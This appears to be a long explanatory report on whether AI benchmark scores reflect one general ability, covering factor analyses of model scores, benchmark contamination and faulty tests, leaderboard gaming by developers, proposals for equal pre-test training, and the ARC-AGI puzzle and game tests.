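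The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. The two worlds are extremes, and Burnham thinks there is surely some carry-over between tasks.

The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. In the deep world, a model with a high score should do well on those too. In the contingent world, Burnham writes, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Models could keep improving on all tasks, but only while developers have the money to work on all of them at once.

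### A second component that matches Claude

Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its largest weights are fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so no single subject dominates. Half is much less than the 90% that Krakauer found with five benchmarks, but Burnham used more benchmarks, and more varied ones. The estimates may even have raised his figure, since scores estimated from similar models tend to follow the general pattern.

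Burnham then compared the size of each component with what random data of the same shape would produce. Only the second component was larger than this, and only slightly. Its largest positive weights are on benchmarks in which a model operates a computer, does simulated office work or plays the factory-building game Factorio. Its largest negative weights are on questions about videos, puzzles about physical scenes and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham first described the component as roughly "good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and maths", and a colleague identified the pattern as Claude's.

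The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The component is uncorrelated with the first one by construction, so it reflects what a model is good at relative to its general level. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index, but the two models are at opposite ends of this component.

Burnham counts this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. But he says the evidence isn't very strong, since the component is barely distinguishable from noise and models could specialise somewhat even if a single ability determined most of their scores. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, because a company that could improve everything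 by raising one ability would have less reason to buy separate data for each industry. This is also inconclusive, since training on one industry's data might improve a model's work in others.

### How a trend over time can imitate an ability

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a large general factor. Suppose that release date supplies three quarters of the variance in every benchmark score and that the rest is independent from one benchmark to the next. If $t$ is a model's release date and $e_j$ is whatever is peculiar to benchmark $j$, both rescaled to a variance of 1, the model's score is

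$$z_j = \sqrt{0.75}\; t + \sqrt{0.25}\; e_j$$

Any two benchmarks have only $t$ in common, so they correlate at $\sqrt{0.75} \times \sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.75. With five benchmarks, the first component captures $(1 + 4 \times 0.75)/5$, or 80%, of the variance. But models released on the same day have the same $t$, so among them the correlations are zero, and a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its scores on the others. An analyst who pooled models from several years would find a large general factor, but it would not help them choose between two current models.

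Krakauer found that release date explained between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in his 19 models' scores. He then subtracted a straight-line trend from each benchmark's scores. In the example, this would have removed the correlations, but in his data all ten were still positive, with a mean of 0.71, and the first component captured 77% of the remaining variance.

We can use these figures to estimate how much of the general factor comes from the trend. If release date explains 60% of the variance in each benchmark's scores, which is typical, the trend alone makes any two benchmarks correlate at 0.60. The remaining 40% of the variance correlates at 0.71 between benchmarks, which adds 0.28 (0.40 × 0.71). The total, 0.88, is almost exactly the average correlation needed for a first component to explain 90% of the variance. Roughly two thirds of the correlation therefore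 comes from newer models being better at everything, and one third from differences between models of similar age.

Neither the trend over time nor the correlation that remains after subtracting it shows whether a single ability lies behind the scores. A single ability that improved every year would also produce a trend, so subtracting the trend may remove some of that ability. The remaining correlation needn't come from a single ability either, because companies release large, expensive models and small, cheap ones at the same time, and that difference could affect scores on many benchmarks at once.

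### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns tested this explanation on 4,395 downloadable models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Their scores came from 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that ranges from formal logic to recognising sarcasm. The mean correlation between subtasks was 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and the logarithm of a model's parameter count explained 47% of the differences in that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a stand-in for model size, and that the general ability Ilić and Gignac reported is best explained in the same way. (In their data, size explained 25%.)

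Parameter count alone doesn't explain the general factor. Most of the factor remained when Kearns subtracted the effect of size from the subtask scores. The mean correlation fell only to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. The factor could still reflect other resources, such as training data, since two models with 7 billion parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text.

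Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, treats size as a cause of abilities and not as an ability. It has two steps. A model $j$ with $n_j$ parameters has several latent capabilities, and its level on capability $c$ is

$$f_{cj} = w_c \log n_j + u_{cj}$$

where $w_c$ is how strongly size affects that capability and $u_{cj}$ is everything else about the model that affects it. The model's score on subtask $i$ is then a weighted sum of its capabilities plus an error:

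$$b_{ij} = \sum_c L_{ic}\, f_{cj} + e_{ij}$$

Before fitting this, Kearns transforms the raw percentages to undo the S-shaped curve between capability and score, and to allow for guessing.

This model replaces one factor that explains 72% of the shared variance with three main capabilities that explain 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns argues that including size exposed the dominant factor as an illusion. However, an ordinary factor analysis of the transformed scores, with no information about size, produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor disappeared because of the transformation. Size still explains 38% to 55% of the differences in each capability. The capabilities begin to rise at successively larger model sizes, so they may partly just separate easy subtasks from hard ones.

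Kearns also checked how well the capabilities predict scores on a new test, using each of the 19 subtasks in turn as the new test. Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18 subtasks, used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the new one to learn how the capabilities relate to it, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
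| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Five principal components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The comparison with size is more informative, because predictions from scores on other subtasks had less than half the error of predictions from size. They would be little better if the general factor were only a proxy for size. These are still correlations, as Kearns acknowledges, and cannot show that a capability causes any score.

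### Has the general factor weakened?

If developers are specialising more, models should have less in common than they used to. Krakauer tested this by dividing the models into four periods and analysing each period separately, using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
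| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to every company following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and the fall to specialisation, as some companies began to train models to reason at length and others tuned theirs for code. In the last period he also sees signs of a second factor, which separates models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a lot.

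The samples are too small to support most of this. Even if the four benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance by chance with four models and about 72% with three, so the reported 64% and 79% are barely higher. The results for the middle two periods are more reliable, because with seven or eight models, random scores would exceed 64% less than one time in twenty. Krakauer's own test did not confirm a second factor in any sample large enough to check, and he describes the second factor in the last period as only suggestive.

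A fall from 92% to 80%, or even to 64%, could also happen without any specialisation. Suppose that each of the four benchmark scores is the sum of one shared ability and an independent quirk with a variance of 1. If the ability has a variance of 9 among the models in one period, the benchmarks correlate at 0.9 and the first component captures 92.5% of the variance. If the models in a later period are more alike, and the ability has a variance of only 1, the correlations drop to 0.5 and the first component's share drops to 62.5%. The ability contributes to each score as before, but the differences in it between models are no longer large compared with the quirks.

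Saturation has a similar effect. Once most models get nearly every question on a benchmark right, the remaining differences mostly reflect luck and errors in the answer key. If three benchmarks correlate at 0.9 and the fourth has become noise, the first component captures 70% of the variance. By late 2024, the best models were close to the ceiling on several of Krakauer's benchmarks. When he pooled the 22 models with complete scores on these four benchmarks, including weak early models, the first component still captured 93%.

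Krakauer also reports that after he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations were negative, which he interprets as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But arithmetic accounts for the negative correlations. A first component with nearly equal weights is close to a model's average score, and what remains after subtracting an average has to add up to about zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally must have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. However, MATH still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which suggests that hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate skills.

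### Tests that developers had little reason to prepare for

Burnham suggests comparing models' general scores with their results on an unusual benchmark that they have not seen in training. The models with the highest general scores should also do best on the unusual benchmark in the deep world, but there is no reason to expect this in the contingent world.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) come closest so far to such a comparison in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They first analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. (If the models differ widely in age and size, those differences will have inflated this figure.) They then adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. In Raven's matrices, the model has to find the missing piece in a three-by-three grid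 of patterns. In the second test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes it could have ruled out. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule (colour, shape or number) that changes without warning, and has to work out the current rule from being told whether each choice was right.

The models' average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, as expected in the deep world. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Among the six models with scores on both, they correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract puzzles.

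With so few models, none of these correlations is precise. The 95% interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.97 for the first, −0.57 to 0.68 for the second and 0.20 to 0.99 for the third. Two of the ten models took Raven's matrices with their reasoning switched off because they otherwise reached their output limit, and this could have distorted the ranking.

The correlation may also be low because models have trouble reading pictures. In all three tests, models did better with text than with images. GPT-5's score on the box search rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added to the picture a text description that contained no new information. People did better with pictures on Raven's matrices, getting 81% right, compared with about 44% on the text version. If trouble with pictures explains the low correlation, the result would suggest that vision is separate from general ability, but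 wouldn't show that abstract reasoning is. Vision also appears at one end of Burnham's second component.

The models have probably read a lot about these tests too, since Raven's matrices date from 1938 and the card-sorting test from 1948. Developers have had less reason to train for them than for programming benchmarks, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they have done so.

### An uneven leader

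Current models are uneven even on standard subjects. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. If a single ability determined performance on all benchmarks, a model's subject scores would match its general score apart from noise.

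Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics at its release but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A second organisation that tests models, in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also put Astra behind on programming, and put it behind overall as well:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | 166 | 164 |
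| Epoch AI, mathematics | 170 | below 170 |
| Epoch AI, software engineering | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis, general | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis, coding agents | 67 | 70 |

Which model is "more capable" therefore depends on which tests go into the total. Gaps of two or three points on Epoch AI's scale are within the usual uncertainty, and a subject score can rest on as few as two informative benchmarks. On the coding index, each model also ran in its own developer's harness. But the same weakness has since appeared in another evaluation. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first across 206 tasks from 11 fields but still called it "bad at software engineering".

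Astra's scores in mathematics and software differ by six points. This gap is small compared with the 40 points between Astra and GPT-4, but three times Astra's general lead over Fable 5.1. A single score can thus describe several years of progress well but be a poor guide to the differences between current rivals. We would expect this pattern in the deep world with some specialisation on top, but also if developers had improved every ability at roughly the same pace.

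Saturation may soon hide some of the unevenness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI publishes a subject score only when at least two benchmark scores fall between 5% and 95%, so the 98% doesn't count towards the two.

### Experiments that could settle it

The evidence so far comes from comparing finished models, which differ in age, size, training data and developer. Researchers could isolate the effect of training data by taking several copies of the same model, training one on programming, another on mathematics and a third on more ordinary text, with the same amount of computation for each, and then testing every copy on every subject. In the deep world, programming practice would raise scores in law and medicine nearly as much as in programming, while in the contingent world it would raise little besides programming scores.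 The result would probably fall somewhere in between, so it would be useful to measure how many points a model gains in other subjects for each point it gains in the one it practised.

The researchers would have to choose the tests in advance and ensure that the extra training did not also teach skills the tests share, such as following the answer format. Otherwise a model might improve in every subject only because it had learned to take tests. They would also need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, since a large model may transfer more of what it learns than a small one.

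Kearns suggests intervening differently, by altering the circuits inside a model that seem to support a particular capability. If damaging the circuits for arithmetic also lowered scores in reading and law, the three subjects would share some circuits. If only arithmetic scores fell, arithmetic would be at least partly separate from the other two. Brain damage provides similar evidence in the debate about human intelligence, but with a model, researchers can choose where to do the damage and can undo it afterwards.

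Outsiders who can't train or alter large models can still use unusual tests, but Burnham points out that nobody outside the companies knows what a model was trained on, so outsiders can't be sure which tests are unusual for it. He also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may give a false impression of how often general ability fails to carry over. Researchers could avoid this second problem by committing, before they run a test, to publish the results.

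Researchers would also need many more models than anyone has used so far, preferably of similar age and size, so that differences in age or size couldn't create the correlation. If ten models show a correlation of 0.5 between the general scale and the unusual test, the true value could be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.86. That range is consistent both with no connection at all and with a single ability that determines nearly everything. With fifty models, the range would be 0.26 to 0.68, which would rule out both.

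## How benchmark scores rise without the ability they are named for

A benchmark score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the ability the benchmark is named for, though researchers who study the general factor usually take scores at face value. The training data may have included the answers, the questions may contain clues, or the developer may have trained the model for that kind of test. Companies may also publish only their best results, and the questions or answer keys may be wrong.

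### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The projects and their original fixes are public, so a developer who trains a model on public code may also be training it on the answers.

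In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact line that had changed when given only a task's ID.

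A model that remembers a fix might have solved the task anyway, but in one case memory clearly helped. The hidden tests for a task from Django, a web framework, require a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the option. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The record had risen by about as much in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

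The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. But OpenAI published the original fixes next to examples of what the models, including its own, recalled, so readers can compare them.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests, and that outsiders can't measure it without the training data. Even with the data, searching for exact copies of test questions wouldn't be enough, because training on a reworded question can also raise a model's score. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study this "soft" contamination and warn that contaminated training data makes benchmark scores a biased estimate of how well a model handles problems unlike those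 it has seen.

### Faulty questions and tests

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks, out of the 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The most common fault was tests that required a detail the task description left out. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for additional problems, as in a task that describes one bug in a mathematics program but tests for three.

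These 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug as described but didn't meet the hidden requirements would score about 84%. Contamination could raise a model's score above that, because a model that had memorized the original fixes could reproduce the details the tests check for.

A ceiling like this also distorts a combined index. The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index rises to 100%, so a score of 84% would count as informative and as a sign that the model still had room to improve.

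OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers put the share of broken tasks at 34.1%, and AI agents working with a researcher put it at 27.4%.

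Some of these faults raise scores directly. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' main complaint was that the tests were too thin, so an incomplete fix could pass. The other faulty tasks, 24.7% of the total, had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model that failed all of those could score at most 75.3%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. Models may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them from training. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

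Epoch AI has begun to review benchmarks itself. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October it graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are, but it is notable that half of them couldn't be judged. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes the results of audits and checks for leaked answers, a list of the hidden requirements, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

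### Shortcuts in the questions

A model can also get the right answer from clues that the makers of a test didn't notice. The Winograd Schema Challenge, from 2011, was meant to test common sense. In one example, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed or repaired. The model must decide whether "it" means the tree or the roof. But people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model could choose the roof for "repaired" without understanding what happened.

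In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked for such clues in 2021. They made the test sentences nonsensical and gave them to RoBERTa, an early language model that had sometimes scored more than 80% on the real test. RoBERTa still scored at least 60% on the altered sentences, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

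We can use these figures to estimate how much the clues raised the score. If they revealed the answers to a fifth of the questions and RoBERTa guessed the rest, it would score 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. A score of 80% on the real test is 30 points better than guessing, so clues this strong would account for 10 of those points. The other 20 could come from common sense, or from clues that the alterations destroyed.

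Earlier work had already found signs of such clues, and in 2019 other researchers released WinoGrande, a larger test that used an algorithm to filter out sentences containing them. But a filter can only remove the kinds of clue it looks for. Another check is to reword a question without changing its meaning. Erik Arakelyan and colleagues reworded sentences that six models had classified correctly, and the models changed up to 58% of their decisions on sentences from outside their training data. These models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

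### Training for the test

Developers can prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating similar to the Elo rating in chess.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data from Arena conversations. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o chose between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the collection of academic multiple-choice questions.

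| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The extra training did improve the model's answers to the kinds of questions Arena users ask, at least as judged by GPT-4o. But anyone who took the win rate as a measure of general quality would have seen a large improvement that MMLU didn't show.

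A company that collects many Arena questions one month has an advantage the next, because some of them repeat. New questions arrive every day, which should make the Arena harder to prepare for, but 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third between them.

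### Publishing only the best result

Chatbot Arena also allowed some companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

To test how much chance could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. A company that could hide the lower score would gain those points without improving its model. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about 20 points above its true level.

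Real versions differ, so companies can gain more by choosing among them. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Choosing the better one is partly legitimate, because people may really prefer its answers. But its score still tends to be too high, because the top-scoring version has usually benefited from luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the gain.

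Most of the team worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose this. Their main recommendation is that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. This would prevent Cohere, as well as its rivals, from withholding scores.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A simple model shows how this happens to a benchmark. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its ability and its preparation for that particular test, and that the two are independent. If ability has a variance of 9 across models and preparation has a variance of 1, the correlation between score and ability is

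$$r = \sqrt{\frac{9}{9 + 1}} = 0.95$$

Now suppose the score starts to affect sales, and some developers prepare their models much more than others, until preparation also has a variance of 9. The correlation drops to $\sqrt{9/18}$, or 0.71, and the ranking becomes much less reliable. But if every developer adds the same amount of preparation, all the scores rise while the variance of preparation stays at 1 and the correlation stays at 0.95.

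Developers have good reason to prepare for benchmarks, because they know how to do it. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

Combining benchmarks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an index uses five equally difficult benchmarks, and the developer of model X trains the model for the programming benchmark without improving it at anything else. The last column gives the capability that best fits all five scores, using the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index with a slope of 0.1.

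| Model | Programming benchmark | Each of the other four | Average | Points above the benchmarks' difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X before training | 60% | 60% | 60% | 4.1 |
| X after training | 90% | 60% | 66% | 6.6 |
| Y | 64% | 64% | 64% | 5.8 |

X goes from 1.7 points behind Y to almost a point ahead, although Y is still better on four of the five benchmarks. Models often take the record on the real index by margins of this size. With 20 benchmarks instead of five, the same training would raise X's average only to 61.5%, and Y would stay ahead. An ability profile would also show that X had improved at only one thing, though not whether it had become a better programmer or just better at the test.

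### How often benchmark makers check what they measure

Many benchmarks are only weakly linked to the ability they are named for, even before developers optimise for them. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed an initial 46,114 papers to 522, from which 29 experts selected the 445. For each benchmark, the experts answered 21 questions about the ability it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. When two experts coded a sample of 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the review's percentages are approximate.

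The experts found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

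It makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, for example by testing separately whether models can follow the answer format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task. Exams for pupils without calculators use convenient numbers, so they are a poor test of arithmetic with awkward ones.
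4. Explain the limitations of any questions taken from older tests.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some questions secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models, and report the uncertainty.
7. Analyse the errors to find out whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Explain why the benchmark is good evidence of the ability.

The review applies this list to GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. It describes GSM8K as a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. It expresses more doubt about treating the same scores as evidence of "logical reasoning".

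### Hardt's reply: give every model the same practice

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He thinks they are broken but fixable. His research with colleagues supports using them more modestly, to rank models rather than to measure how good they are.

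In image recognition, even small changes to a set of test images could lower a system's accuracy, but systems that did better on one set usually did better on others too. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that rankings of language models matched much less closely across benchmarks. They ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put roughly one pair in four in opposite orders, on average.

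Hardt and his colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to unequal preparation. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out that developers increasingly include material related to popular tests in a model's training. They distinguish this from contamination, which they consider malpractice, but it can still make newer models look better than they are. On GSM8K, newer models scored 19 percentage points higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. After the researchers gave all the models the same practice on the task, the gap fell to half a point.

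Zhang and colleagues did the same for all 24 benchmarks, training each model on a benchmark's practice questions before giving it the test. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks disagreed, on average, about the order of only one pair of models in eight. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and between the two mathematics benchmarks it went from 0.55 to 0.84. Basic models that were better at predicting text before the practice also tended to score higher after it, which suggests that the practice revealed a difference that already existed.

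*Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that under current rules the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers do, at least one could do better by training its model differently while the others change nothing. If the organisers tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

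### What equal practice leaves open

These results are good evidence that some disagreements between benchmarks come from how well models were prepared for them rather than from different abilities. That weakens the case for many separate abilities. Zhang and colleagues also see a sign that one latent factor dominates, because the first principal component explained 86% of the variance in scores after the practice. But their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a range that wide can produce a large general factor by itself. Within a single model family, where size is one of the main differences, the first component explained even more of the variance, at 93%.

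It is also unclear whether the rankings of the best current models would agree as closely. The 24 benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions and include none of the long programming tasks on which leading companies now compete. Outsiders generally can't retrain those companies' models as they please, and many benchmarks have no practice questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a solution to the lack of practice questions. Each model learns from a single example and then practises on the benchmark's own questions by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. This made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much more similar.

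Equal practice also changes what the test measures to what Zhang and colleagues call a model's "potential". This is useful to someone who plans to train the model further. Someone who wants to use a model as it is should prefer the one that already does the task well, even if only because its developer prepared it.

Practice also doesn't fix a bad test. If the questions contain clues to the answers, all the models can learn to use them, and the rankings may agree for that reason. If the tests reject correct answers, practice may teach models to give the answers the tests expect. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how good the best model is. A company that wants to let a model fix software without supervision needs a reliable score to know how often the fixes will fail.

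## What the ARC-AGI puzzle tests have shown

Besides retraining every model before a test, one way to deal with unequal preparation is to use only tasks that nobody could have prepared for. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began in 2019 to accompany his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now develops the tests and runs a yearly contest. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the foundation keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private, so developers can't train models on the answers. Even so, AI systems have gone from near-zero to high scores on all three versions.

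### How a grid puzzle works

A puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI consists of two to six pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and a new "before" grid. The solver has to find the rule that turns each "before" into its "after" and apply it to the new grid. For example, every "before" grid might contain several shapes and one coloured cell in a corner, while the "after" grid contains only the largest shape, repainted in that cell's colour. In the first pair, the largest shape may also be the leftmost, so "keep the leftmost shape" would fit just as well. If the largest shape in the second pair is on the right, only the rule about size fits both pairs. Case and Danger call this "science in miniature" in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

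An answer counts only if every cell is right. Grids can be as large as 30 × 30 cells, with ten possible colours for each cell. Even a 3 × 3 grid has a billion possible colourings, so a random guess is very unlikely to be right. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone shares, such as movement, counting and symmetry. People solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds on average.

The first programs to make progress used brute force. They had a library of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or changing a colour, and tried combinations until one turned every "before" into its "after". According to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles this way. The method struggles with longer rules because each added step multiplies the number of possible programs. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs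 and 100 million four-step ones.

### From GPT-3 to ARC-AGI-2

Language models did even worse at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had vastly increased model size and training data in between. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* described this as an ability, never shown by earlier GPT models, to adapt to new tasks. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so the format was familiar, but the private puzzles were new to it.

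The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve, and most rules now combine several steps. People need about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 24% in the 2025 contest, where entries have to run on limited hardware. The winning team, from NVIDIA, generated many practice puzzles and also trained its model during the test on the examples in the puzzles it was solving.

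ARC-AGI-2 remained a hard test for little more than a year. A Chinese model with downloadable weights, released at the end of July 2026, scored 61.4% at four cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 89.0% at two cents per puzzle, slightly above o3's score with extra computation.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. At each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. A language model gets the grid as text. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. In the game s5i5, for example, clicking on certain cells extends, retracts or rotates coloured parts, and the player has to find out which cells do what. Each game has at least six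 levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

The designers tried to rule out two ways of winning without understanding a game. Random play must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts. Two games are probably too similar if a program that solves both is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", because the foundation has to send them to AI companies' servers to test their models. The foundation reserves the last 55 for the contest.

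### Scoring by number of actions

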